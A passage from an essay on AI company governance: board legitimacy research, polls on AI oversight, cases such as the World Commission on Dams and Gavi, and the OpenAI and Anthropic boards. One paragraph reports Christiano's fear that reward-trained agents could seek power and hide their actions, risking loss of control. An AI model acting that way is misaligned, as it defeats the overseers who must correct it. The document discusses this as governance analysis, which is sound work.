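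Average confidence was similar across ICANN's business, government, civil society and other sectors, and across regions of the world. This is more surprising, because Jongen and Scholte had reason to expect more confidence from businesses, which have a lot of power in ICANN and gain a lot from it, and less from governments, which have only a secondary role. A board on which several groups have seats can apparently keep the confidence of the groups with less influence.

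It isn't clear how much of this confidence comes from ICANN's constituency seats, because there is no version of ICANN with a board of independents to compare it with. People who thoroughly distrust the organisation may also have stopped attending its meetings, and only 41 per cent of the community members the researchers approached agreed to an interview. For an AI company, the drop in confidence outside the core is probably the more important result. Seats for users and civil society might satisfy the organisations that fill them while most of the people affected don't know the board exists.

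A later paper, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, used answers from 467 participants to study what their confidence depended on, covering ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance. Procedure corresponds roughly to input legitimacy and performance to output legitimacy. The participants attached high importance to many features of the institution. But they could rate everything as important without having to choose, so such ratings can't show which kind of legitimacy people would give up for the other.

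An experiment can make people weigh who takes part in an institution (input) against how well it works (output) by describing the institution to different people and varying the two independently. Pan and colleagues came close to this design. In their study, who made the decision was an input, and agreement with the decision was a rough measure of output, though people can like a bad decision. If we treat them this way, output mattered much more, at least for single posts on which people already had firm opinions. A global institution or an AI board works for years on questions that few people have thought about, so the balance could differ there.

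### A hearing or a seat

Pan and colleagues' participants watched other people's cases, but for people directly involved, how a decision-maker treats them can matter a great deal. Hollander-Blumoff's *Just Negotiation* describes the research on *procedural justice* that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began in the 1970s. In their experiments, people were more satisfied with a dispute process if they thought it fair, whether or not the outcome was fair or favourable to them. Later researchers found similar effects in courts, arbitration, mediation, workplaces, families and encounters with the police. People who thought a process fair were also more willing to abide by the decision and more likely to see the authority behind it as legitimate.

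Thibaut and Walker also found that people wanted much of the control over the process even when someone else controlled the decision. Suppose a digital rights group wants an outside safety test before an AI company releases a model. A hearing gives the group some control over the process, because the group can present evidence and answer the company's arguments. A seat on the board would also give it some control over the decision.

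The fair-process effect doesn't seem to require a seat on the board. People who go to court have no representative on the bench, and drivers stopped by the police have no say in the officer's decision, yet both are more willing to accept the result when they are treated fairly. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that a chance to express their views makes people see a procedure as fairer, whatever the outcome, and that merely knowing they have this right can help, even if they don't use it. Authorities also gain acceptance when they explain how they reached a decision. A board of independent experts could do all of this. A seat may still add something, since these findings come from settings where the people affected never had one.

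However, an AI company can't give each of its millions of users a hearing. Someone has to speak for them, so the people whose acceptance the company wants don't take part themselves. Hollander-Blumoff raises this problem for legal negotiation, which lawyers usually conduct without their clients. Most of the research deals with people who receive a decision about their own affairs, so we don't know from it whether a client also experiences the process as fair when the lawyer does. A staff representative on an AI board might likewise believe that the other members had listened, while the staff see only that they lost. Freeman and Langbein's interviews on negotiated rules have the same gap, because the satisfied people were the ones who had taken part.

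So people who have a representative on the board aren't automatically heard. A board could hear them better by inviting written comments from anyone, publishing its reasons, and answering the main objections by name. This would cost much less than redesigning the board, and it would work with either expert mediators or constituency representatives.

Fair treatment also has limits. Pan and colleagues cite the legal psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that the largest group of people equate legitimacy with getting the result they wanted. An employee who expects to lose a job because of a new model may think the hearing was completely fair and still oppose the release just as strongly.

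### Polls on who should oversee AI

The American polls on AI from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern which institution should be in charge, and seldom who should sit on its board. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes the most useful one, a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 that separated writing the rules from testing the models. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which voters picked one overseer from a list. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) includes a choice between two levels of government, and MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) covers a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll about a new agency.

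| Source | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should create rules for companies developing AI | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
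| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 people, February–March 2026 | Whether the federal or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, state 15%, not sure 33% |
| MediaPost | US voters, autumn 2026 | Whether a bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% in favour |

The answer options shaped these results. In the Fox News poll, the tech industry came first only because support for government was split across three options, which together drew 61 per cent. In the Gallup survey, where people could evidently choose more than one answer, just over half accepted companies writing shared rules, but very few wanted each company to write its own. When the Annenberg researchers recorded "not sure" as an answer, a third of people gave it. Question wording may also affect results. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too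 Fast*, compared five polls from 2026 that each worded the question differently, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent.

Gallup's figures on testing are the best evidence that Americans want independent experts for at least one job. Experts led the government by 24 points and the companies by 35, which fits the view that experts have their strongest claim on questions of fact. The figures don't show whether people want someone else to write the rules, because the reported answers on rule-writing don't include independent experts.

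Support is even higher for measures that pollsters describe as independent. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults, 89 per cent of whom favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it.

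Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, treats the 86 per cent as the will of the people and argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. The poll doesn't support the claim that it must be representative, though the argument may still be good. The question was about standards and didn't specify who would write them. Respondents most likely took "independent" to mean independent of the AI companies. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, and 43 per cent of Verasight's respondents thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, against 9 per cent who thought they would mainly protect the public. A government laboratory, a panel of professors and a council of unions and consumer groups could all be independent in this sense, so someone who wants any one of them could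 answer yes.

Another poll seems to show support for ordinary citizens. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that voters of both parties thought the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The pollsters questioned 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and the comparison leaves out experts. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, so many of them probably don't want to spend time overseeing it.

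Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, although elected politicians are the obvious people to decide on the public's behalf. This lack of confidence may explain part of the appeal of a bipartisan agency. On US commissions of this kind, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the law limits how many members can belong to one party. Members may be experts, but the limit also makes the commission a modest hybrid board, with the two parties as its constituencies.

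To find out which kind of board people prefer, a pollster would have to describe the boards to respondents. One group could read that five independent scientists had approved a model, another that five people chosen by workers, users, investors and others had approved it, and a third that a mixed board had approved it. Other groups could read that the same boards had rejected it. The answers from people who disliked the decision would be the most informative, because a board needs legitimacy most when people object to its decision.

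### Trust that a board has not earned

All of these researchers measure whether people believe an institution is legitimate, not whether it deserves that belief. Jongen and Scholte say explicitly that they study only the belief. This belief matters in practice because people who regard an authority as legitimate tend to follow its rules even when a decision goes against them. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court, which settled the disputed presidential election of 2000 without lasting damage to its standing.

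But people can believe something without good reason. In the Facebook experiment, no expert had looked at any of the posts, and every decision was random. The panel still scored higher than the jury because of its description alone. An AI company could get the same benefit by appointing well-known scientists to a panel, showing them little, and ignoring their advice.

Constituency seats can also attract more trust than they deserve. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found that participants' views of inequality within ICANN were unrelated to how legitimate they thought it was. Participants gave more weight to other aspects of its purpose, procedures and performance. If some groups at ICANN do have unfairly little influence, a survey of confidence wouldn't reveal it. At an AI company, a small rights group might be content with its seat even if it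 lost every important vote.

Whether a board deserves trust depends on facts that an opinion poll can't establish, such as who can remove its members, whether they see the unpublished safety tests, and what happens when they say no. A company could publish those facts and then ask people again. Any trust that remained would be better founded than trust based on the members' reputations. However, companies have some reason to avoid this test, since Pan and colleagues cite research in which greater openness did not increase trust.

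## Cases from other technologies and global institutions

A board's history can sometimes show whether it deserves trust, which polls can't do. Disputes over dams, global health, human embryos and nuclear waste have led governments and institutions to try very different arrangements, from a commission of declared opponents to a single official who had to broker a deal.

### Opponents on the World Commission on Dams

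By the 1990s, protests had made large dams slow and expensive to build. Many protesters blamed the World Bank, which lent money for the dams. In April 1997 the Bank and IUCN, a conservation body, brought 39 people from different sides of the dispute to Gland in Switzerland, where they agreed to set up an independent commission. Dubash, Dupar and colleagues (2001) followed the commission while it worked and interviewed people on every side for *A Watershed in Global Governance*. Their assessment is independent of the commission but not entirely detached, since one of the three organisations that produced it also had a seat on the commission's advisory forum.

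Choosing the members took months. Staff of the Bank and IUCN first picked a chair, Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister. Dam builders accepted him because he had approved a large dam, and campaigners because he had fought apartheid. But campaigners called the staff's first list of ten commissioners "an insult", since it included no active opponents of dams and nobody who directly represented the affected communities. They threatened to leave, the staff threatened to go ahead without them, and Asmal threatened to resign. The staff then let a few people from the interest groups help choose the members, and in January 1998 they agreed on twelve names.

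The main addition was Medha Patkar, who led protests against dams on India's Narmada river. A Brazilian movement of people affected by dams thought most of the commissioners favoured dams, but stayed in the process because she was there. The other commissioners included the chief executive of ABB, an engineering company that supplied dam projects, and an official from China's water ministry. All the commissioners served in a personal capacity, so no group could instruct them, but they had their seats because particular groups trusted them. This made them informal trustees. One commissioner told the researchers that she both did and did not represent a group.

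The commission, which could only advise, had to review how well large dams had served development and write guidelines for planning, building and retiring them. At the first meeting, in May 1998, a commissioner who worked with displaced people showed photographs of terrible resettlement conditions at one dam to a colleague whose company was supplying it. Two and a half years later, all twelve commissioners then in office signed a single report. If each had independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance of all twelve doing so would have been only 7 per cent.

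Dubash and colleagues attribute the agreement largely to the order in which the commissioners worked. The commissioners first gathered evidence together, from case studies, a survey of 150 dams and hearings in four regions. They did this before debating what makes a dam successful, because in an opening debate each would have defended a position brought from outside. One engineer had never seen how resettled communities lived, and was reportedly very moved when he met them. Asmal also relied on "sufficient consensus", a method the African National Congress had used to hold coalitions together. Under this method, a group settles what it can roughly agree on, leaves the hardest issues for later, and gives no single member a veto. By the time the commissioners reached those issues, they knew one another, and walking out would have wasted two years of work.

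Other people did much of the brokering. The commission's staff came from different sides of the dispute, had the same arguments among themselves, and wrote the text with each commissioner's limits in mind. Drafts circulated about 30 times. Asmal came close to being an expert mediator, but he also signed the result as a member. Luck also helped. A former president of the dam engineers' association left the commission after one meeting, and some commissioners thought they would never have agreed if he had stayed. His replacement, another former president of the association, was unusually willing to listen.

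The same process pulled commissioners away from the groups that had backed them, a problem Dubash and colleagues call "constituency drift". Commissioners from campaigning groups guarded against this by consulting their networks before each meeting. The industry organised much later, and ABB gave up most of its hydropower business while the commission was still at work. ABB's chief executive, who sat on the commission, offered to be replaced by someone the industry trusted more, but the other commissioners didn't want to disturb the relationships they had built. China's member resigned in early 2000, and her government never named a successor.

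The report found that dams had contributed a great deal to development but had too often done unacceptable harm to displaced people, communities downstream, taxpayers and the environment. It set out five values, seven priorities and 26 guidelines, and called for the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous and tribal peoples before anyone built a dam that affected them. Most international campaign groups, several UN agencies and the African Development Bank welcomed the report. India, China, Ethiopia and Nepal objected strongly, and the World Bank decided not to comply with the guidelines.

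*Overreach and Response* (Briscoe, 2010) reproduces the Bank's reasons, which Briscoe helped write as its senior water adviser. The Bank accepted the commission's values and priorities, but thought that requiring consent would give some groups a veto over a state that had to act for everyone. It also wanted to keep working with countries that weren't yet negotiating with their neighbours over shared rivers, whereas the commission wanted lenders to disengage from them. And it expected several rounds of negotiation on each project to rule out almost any dam. Asmal insisted that the guidelines were only advice, but campaigners pressed lenders to enforce them. Brazil warned that if the Bank did so, financing for new dams would stop.

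Many governments also doubted that the commission had any right to make such rules. No World Bank official sat on it, and governments had little part in choosing its members. According to Briscoe, Asmal's successor as water minister told him that following the guidelines would surrender to NGOs the power both ministers had fought for decades to give an elected government. Dubash and colleagues think more government involvement would have driven out the campaigners whose protests had led to the commission. Briscoe, an openly partisan critic, thinks the campaigners hijacked it, but he quotes one of their leaders, Patrick McCully, who also considered the exclusion of governments vital. So people who otherwise disagree think the report could take the form it did because those who would have to carry it out had so little say.

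Secrecy made the report's reception worse. The commission had a 68-member forum of companies, agencies and campaign groups, and hoped its members would promote the report. But the commissioners didn't show them a draft, and many were surprised by the contents. Dubash and colleagues think future commissions should consider circulating interim findings, but that opening the final draft to comment would probably have wrecked the agreement. They conclude that the process was basically sound and that its broad membership is worth copying. But they finished their study only months after the report came out, so they could judge the process better than its results.

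A later paper, *Reflections on the WCD as a mechanism of global governance*, argues that such commissions are better at spreading norms than at making rules. Similarly, if an AI company convened researchers, unions and rights groups, the panel might agree on a standard for safe releases, but investors who had taken no part might feel free to ignore it.

### Funders and recipients on two health boards

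The Global Fund pays for programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Both have governing boards that control large budgets and include many of the people who have to carry out the boards' decisions. The Global Fund's *Board* lists ten donor constituencies, including private foundations and companies, and ten "implementer" constituencies. According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board*, the aim was equality between those who contribute most of the money and those who run the programmes. Gavi's board also has nine members with no professional connection to its work, which makes it a hybrid, like ICANN's.

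| | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 28 | 28 |
| Voting representatives | 20 (ten donors, ten implementers) | 18 |
| Voting unaffiliated members | None | 9, including the chair |
| Non-voting seats | 8 | 1, for the chief executive |

Money largely determines who fills the donors' seats, much as it does with investors' seats. Under rules the donors wrote for themselves, a government new to the Global Fund has to pledge more than a set amount in two successive funding rounds to join a voting constituency. Gavi's donors also divide their five seats by financial commitment, and the United States lost its place because it had not pledged, as reported in Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*.

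To appoint an executive director, the Global Fund's board needs a two-thirds majority in each of its two voting groups, donors and implementers. Neither group can outvote the other, and if everyone votes, it takes four members of one group to block a candidate. If each of the 20 members independently had an 80 per cent chance of voting yes, a candidate would succeed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if the vote had to be unanimous.

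Under the Global Fund's *Bylaws*, members act as representatives of their governments or groups and, subject to that role, in the best interests of the Fund, whereas Delaware law puts the company first. The posts of chair and vice-chair alternate between the two groups every three years. In October 2026 Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair, and Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who has long experience in the communities' and Latin American delegations, became vice-chair.

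Representation on this scale takes time. GFAN's *Guide to Board Meetings* (2025) describes delegations consulting their constituencies from the time the papers arrive, weeks before the board meets. The equal split also makes the board hard to change. Garmaise's *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board* reports that members had struggled for some time to find room for new donor governments without upsetting the balance, and settled on a seat without a vote as a stopgap. Gavi handles some routine matters faster. In June 2026, its governance committee recommended new board members on a no-objection basis, which requires no vote unless someone objects. These examples concern preparation and appointments, so they don't show which fund approves emergency money faster.

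The boards of Gavi and the Global Fund both seat people who could gain from the boards' decisions. One of the members Gavi put forward in June 2026 represents vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, whose industry sells the vaccines Gavi pays for (Gavi, 2026). On the Global Fund's board, the alternate for the private-sector seat leads the drug company Merck's advocacy on infectious diseases, including HIV treatment. Manufacturers know what they can produce and when, which is a good reason to consult them but not necessarily to give them a vote on purchases.

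Gavi's unaffiliated members are a partial remedy. They can't outvote the representatives, who hold two-thirds of the votes, but they can run the committees where a conflict of interest would do the most harm. In July 2026 the board appointed an unaffiliated member to chair its investment committee, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive*. The Global Fund has no unaffiliated voting members. Aidspan's *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, an outside review, compares the Fund with other organisations and discusses independent members, the board's size and its two blocs.

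Recipients still complain about their share of power. The African Constituencies point out that Africa receives more than 70 per cent of the Global Fund's money, while its 46 countries share two voting seats. To block an executive director, these two members would need the support of two other implementers. The constituencies want more seats for themselves, but the imbalance is real. Giving Africa another vote would mean taking one from another region or upsetting the equality of votes between implementers and donors.

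Gavi has a similar problem despite its different design. In Gavi's *Governance Committee meeting minutes* (2026), members say that the board needs to address "voice and power" and ensure that recipient countries' representatives can take part effectively. These members have less reason than the African delegations to exaggerate the problem. One suggestion was to consider a vice-chair from a recipient country, and in July the board gave the post to Mekdes Daba, from Ethiopia. Members also wanted a coming evaluation of the board to cover these questions.

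Donors would have more power than recipients even if they had equal votes, because a donor can stop paying and a recipient usually can't get the money elsewhere. An AI company that gave users and investors equal voting blocs would have the same problem unless its charter limited the influence investors could gain by withholding money.

### A limit on professionals in British embryo regulation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. When Britain had to regulate this technology, few people understood it and many had moral views about it. The Secretary of State appoints all the Authority's members, so no outside group chooses its own representative.

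The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair of the authority it set up: people who are or have been doctors, people who have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, and people who have helped to commission or fund research that uses them. These groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, including at least one doctor and one person who has worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body. If the authority has a chair, a deputy and ten other members, exactly four of the twelve will come from these groups.

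The minimum number of experts gives the authority people who understand the science, and the ceiling stops the professions it regulates from outvoting everyone else. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, chaired the committee that proposed such a body in 1984. The committee wanted a lay chair and many lay members so that the public could trust the body not to serve sectional interests. Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* describes the Act as the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science "democratically accountable". However, this accountability is through a minister, because no constituency can elect or recall the lay members.

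Lay members are neither constituency representatives nor experts in the field. Their role makes sense because deciding whether to grant a licence, like deciding whether to release an AI model, involves questions of value as well as fact. If a laboratory wants to study early miscarriage using donated embryos, a scientist can best judge whether the experiment needs them. Whether the knowledge would justify using them is a question of value, and a researcher who may need a similar licence next year has a stake in the answer.

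A limit on who can sit on a board doesn't determine who makes each decision, because the board can delegate. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority's *Standing orders* (2026) delegate licensing functions and include separate procedures for a licence committee and an executive licensing panel. An AI company could similarly limit industry insiders to a minority of its board but delegate release decisions to a committee made up almost entirely of them, so the limit has to apply to the committee as well.

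Montgomery expected lawmakers to copy the fertilisation authority if it succeeded, and they later adopted a similar principle for the body that oversees the use of human tissue. Under the schedule titled *The human tissue authority*, at least half of that body's members must never have had a professional interest in the activities it regulates. The fertilisation authority has operated for more than 30 years, which is fair evidence that the arrangement is workable and politically acceptable. Its long life is weak evidence about the quality of its decisions, because Britain never ran a board of doctors alongside it for comparison.

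An AI regulator that also barred people with ties to the industry might find the minimum harder to meet than the ceiling.

### A broker who found no host for nuclear waste

In 1987 the US Congress stopped comparing sites for a permanent nuclear waste repository and in effect limited the choice to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The same law created the Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator. Its mandate, quoted in *Transportation Institutional Issues*, was to look for a state or Native American tribe willing to host a repository or a temporary store at a technically suitable site "on reasonable terms". The president chose the negotiator, subject to Senate confirmation.

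The negotiator was a broker but not quite an expert mediator as defined earlier, because he was looking for a host on the federal government's behalf. He had no power to impose a site. According to *Lessons from the Nuclear Waste Negotiator Era of the 1990s* (Bowen, 2024), David Leroy held the post from August 1990 to July 1993, and Richard Stallings from November 1993 to January 1995. The post was vacant for more than two years after Congress created it, and again for several months between the two men's terms.

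In May 1991 Leroy invited every state, territory and recognised tribe to consider hosting a site. Volunteers alone decided whether to continue, and could apply for a grant to study the risks and benefits. In the *Leroy Statement* (2010), he recalls that twenty potential hosts applied for these grants within 19 months, more than anyone had predicted. He was describing his own programme, but the number suggests that people will at least discuss an unwelcome facility if they know they can withdraw.

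None of the twenty became a host. They could apply for a grant without committing to anything, so the applications showed only curiosity. The Center on Global Energy Policy, which published Bowen's study, notes that the stigma of nuclear waste and the perceived risks had made such negotiations sensitive. Volunteers for a temporary store also had reason to fear that it would become permanent, since the waste could leave only if a repository opened somewhere else. Yucca Mountain has still not opened, and Congress has provided no money to move it forward since 2010 because of Nevada's opposition.

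The negotiator also had too little time. Congress abolished the office in 1995 during talks with the Mescalero Apache, as *Consent-Based Siting* recounts. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a mediator has to be able to walk away from the parties. These volunteers instead needed assurance that the negotiator would stay long enough to finish the deal and that the government would then keep its promises for decades. The office could not assure them of either, because Congress could close it at any time.

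Even a willing host might not have been enough. Some years later, a private company obtained a federal licence to store waste on the Goshute tribe's reservation at Skull Valley in Utah. The project failed after the federal land agency, under pressure from one of Utah's senators, blocked preliminary work for a railway line to the site. The negotiator had no part in this plan, but even if he had reached an agreement with a volunteer, people outside it could have stopped the waste from arriving in a similar way.

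These explanations overlap, and it is unclear from the record which mattered most. The Mescalero talks might have succeeded if the office had survived, or state politicians might have blocked them too. The lesson for an AI board is that a mediator who brokers an agreement between staff and investors needs assurance that the company will honour it after the chief executive or the owners change.

### From one case to a general rule

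A case history can show how a mechanism works because it records the steps between a rule and a result. The dams commission shows that declared opponents can sign a joint report, and the interviews show how gathering evidence together helped them do so. Neither can show how often this would work. Researchers studied the commission partly because its agreement was so unexpected, and groups that break up early leave little to study.

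The waste negotiator's failure is equally weak evidence of how often brokers fail. Even if brokers succeeded half the time, any single attempt would be as likely to fail as to succeed. Nobody can rank the arrangements by their results either, because they did different jobs. One body advised, two spent money, one issued licences, and one official looked for a site.

People who had taken no part in the agreements had the power to block both the dam guidelines and the search for a waste site. Some negotiated rules met the same problem when companies without a seat sued. The founders of an AI board can plan for this problem without knowing how common it is. Before the board starts work, they could list everyone able to overturn or ignore its decisions, including investors, regulators and the company's own managers, and decide which of them need a seat, a hearing or a binding contract.

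## Cases from AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each created a body to restrain the company or advise it on matters other than profit. Most members of these bodies are independents, so the companies' histories show how independents fare when staff, investors or managers oppose them. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days.

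### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2023 the nonprofit's directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary in which outsiders had invested billions of dollars. The directors chose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff could vote them out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), 700 of the 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned after four days, and all but one of the other directors eventually left the board.

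A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about safety, as many people had assumed. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check the finding. Fried and Reiter still write that safety was apparently part of the reason. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors who depend on a chief executive for information about safety can't oversee it if they don't believe him. But if the review is right, the directors' failed attempt to replace the chief executive was an ordinary use of a board's power, not a decision to give up profit to prevent a disaster.

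The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 failed because the staff could leave together and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them also had a financial stake in OpenAI, which would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. The directors had told the staff almost nothing about why they removed him, and nobody with comparable bargaining power took the directors' side.

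### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

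Stokel-Walker describes how a release decision normally works. A group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone acting for him, decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can step in, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead. So the committee needs to learn of a problem early and agree on it quickly.

Fried and Reiter add that on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests. On paper, this is far stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance investors' interests against others. A director who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have little to fear from a shareholder's lawsuit.

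Much the same people sit on both boards, which is a weakness. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, the foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. Someone who has approved a product as a company director may therefore have to review it as a foundation director. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she notes that the company has to publish very little about how it is governed.

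Overlapping seats have an advantage, because outside directors tend to do better when they can easily get information about the business, and a company director sees more than a visitor would. However, the foundation's 26 per cent stake creates a conflict of interest that separate boards wouldn't remove. If the committee halts an important release, it may reduce the value of the foundation's largest asset, and therefore the money available for charity.

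The exception in May was Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, to its board and the safety committee. He also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This looks like a sensible compromise because it gives him access to the company's discussions without making him responsible for its commercial decisions.

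Christiano (2026) gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI may soon do AI research by itself, and that each improvement would then produce more and better artificial researchers, possibly leading to superintelligent systems within months. Developers currently train AI agents to maximise reward, and he fears that such agents could learn to seek power and hide their actions. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control is 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

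Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it a lot, for instance by slowing development when necessary and sharing its evidence about risks. He says he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge every developer by results that outsiders can verify.

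Christiano is an independent expert, but he isn't neutral about the size of the danger. That may be an advantage, because in Krishna and Morgan's model a decision-maker does better with advisers who lean in opposite directions, and OpenAI's executives have strong reasons to lean towards release. But no constituency backs him. If he lost an argument on the committee, he could object or resign, and the effect would depend on how many people outside OpenAI cared.

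The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring, could be more useful allies because they have legal power over the nonprofit and no shares in the business. But they can also agree to weaken the arrangement. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list the company's shares at a good price.

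### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders deliberately chose its governance arrangement, whereas OpenAI's grew out of its origins as a nonprofit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Quartz, trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service.

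Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft this design as the company's outside lawyers, and they argue for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, shareholders choose the directors. The trust gives most of that power to people with no financial interest in the outcome. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had earlier proposed the Oversight Board to Facebook, also worked on the design.

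Morley and his co-authors argue that the trust is independent of the company but works closely with it. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider each appointment.

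These rules deal with the lack of information and the lifetime seats that weaken many outside boards. But a trustee's reappointment depends on the other trustees, and no outside group has a say in it. The trust also exists for a purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, rather than for beneficiaries in the usual sense. Only the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce that purpose. If the trustees neglected safety to please investors, the people able to sue would mostly be those who had gained from the neglect.

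Trustees influence a release only indirectly, by choosing the directors who supervise the managers who make the decision. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the company's prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trust.

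Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) often couldn't tell from AI companies' written safety policies who had the final decision or a veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, although a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every point would have scored 75 per cent. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent. The study measures what companies wrote down, and they might do better or worse in practice.

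### The trustees in 2026

In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and in October the trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other two members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One place remained empty.

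Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive is awkward because Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no stake in the company. It doesn't show that he was too friendly to Anthropic as a trustee, but other trustees may now hope for similar jobs, and any who do have a reason not to annoy the people who could offer them. Requiring trustees to wait two or three years before working for the company would reduce this temptation and have few drawbacks.

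Until Stubbs joined, only three people were choosing the majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company in early October, reports that they had also left one of their four board seats empty. With that seat empty, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could lose a vote even if all three voted together.

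All four trustees are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for safety. The trustees' backgrounds may suit the trust's main job of judging people, since a former central banker has probably seen more executives under pressure than most AI researchers have. Their backgrounds are less suitable if a director asks whether a particular test result should stop a release, because the trustees would have to rely on someone else's reading of the evidence.

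### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
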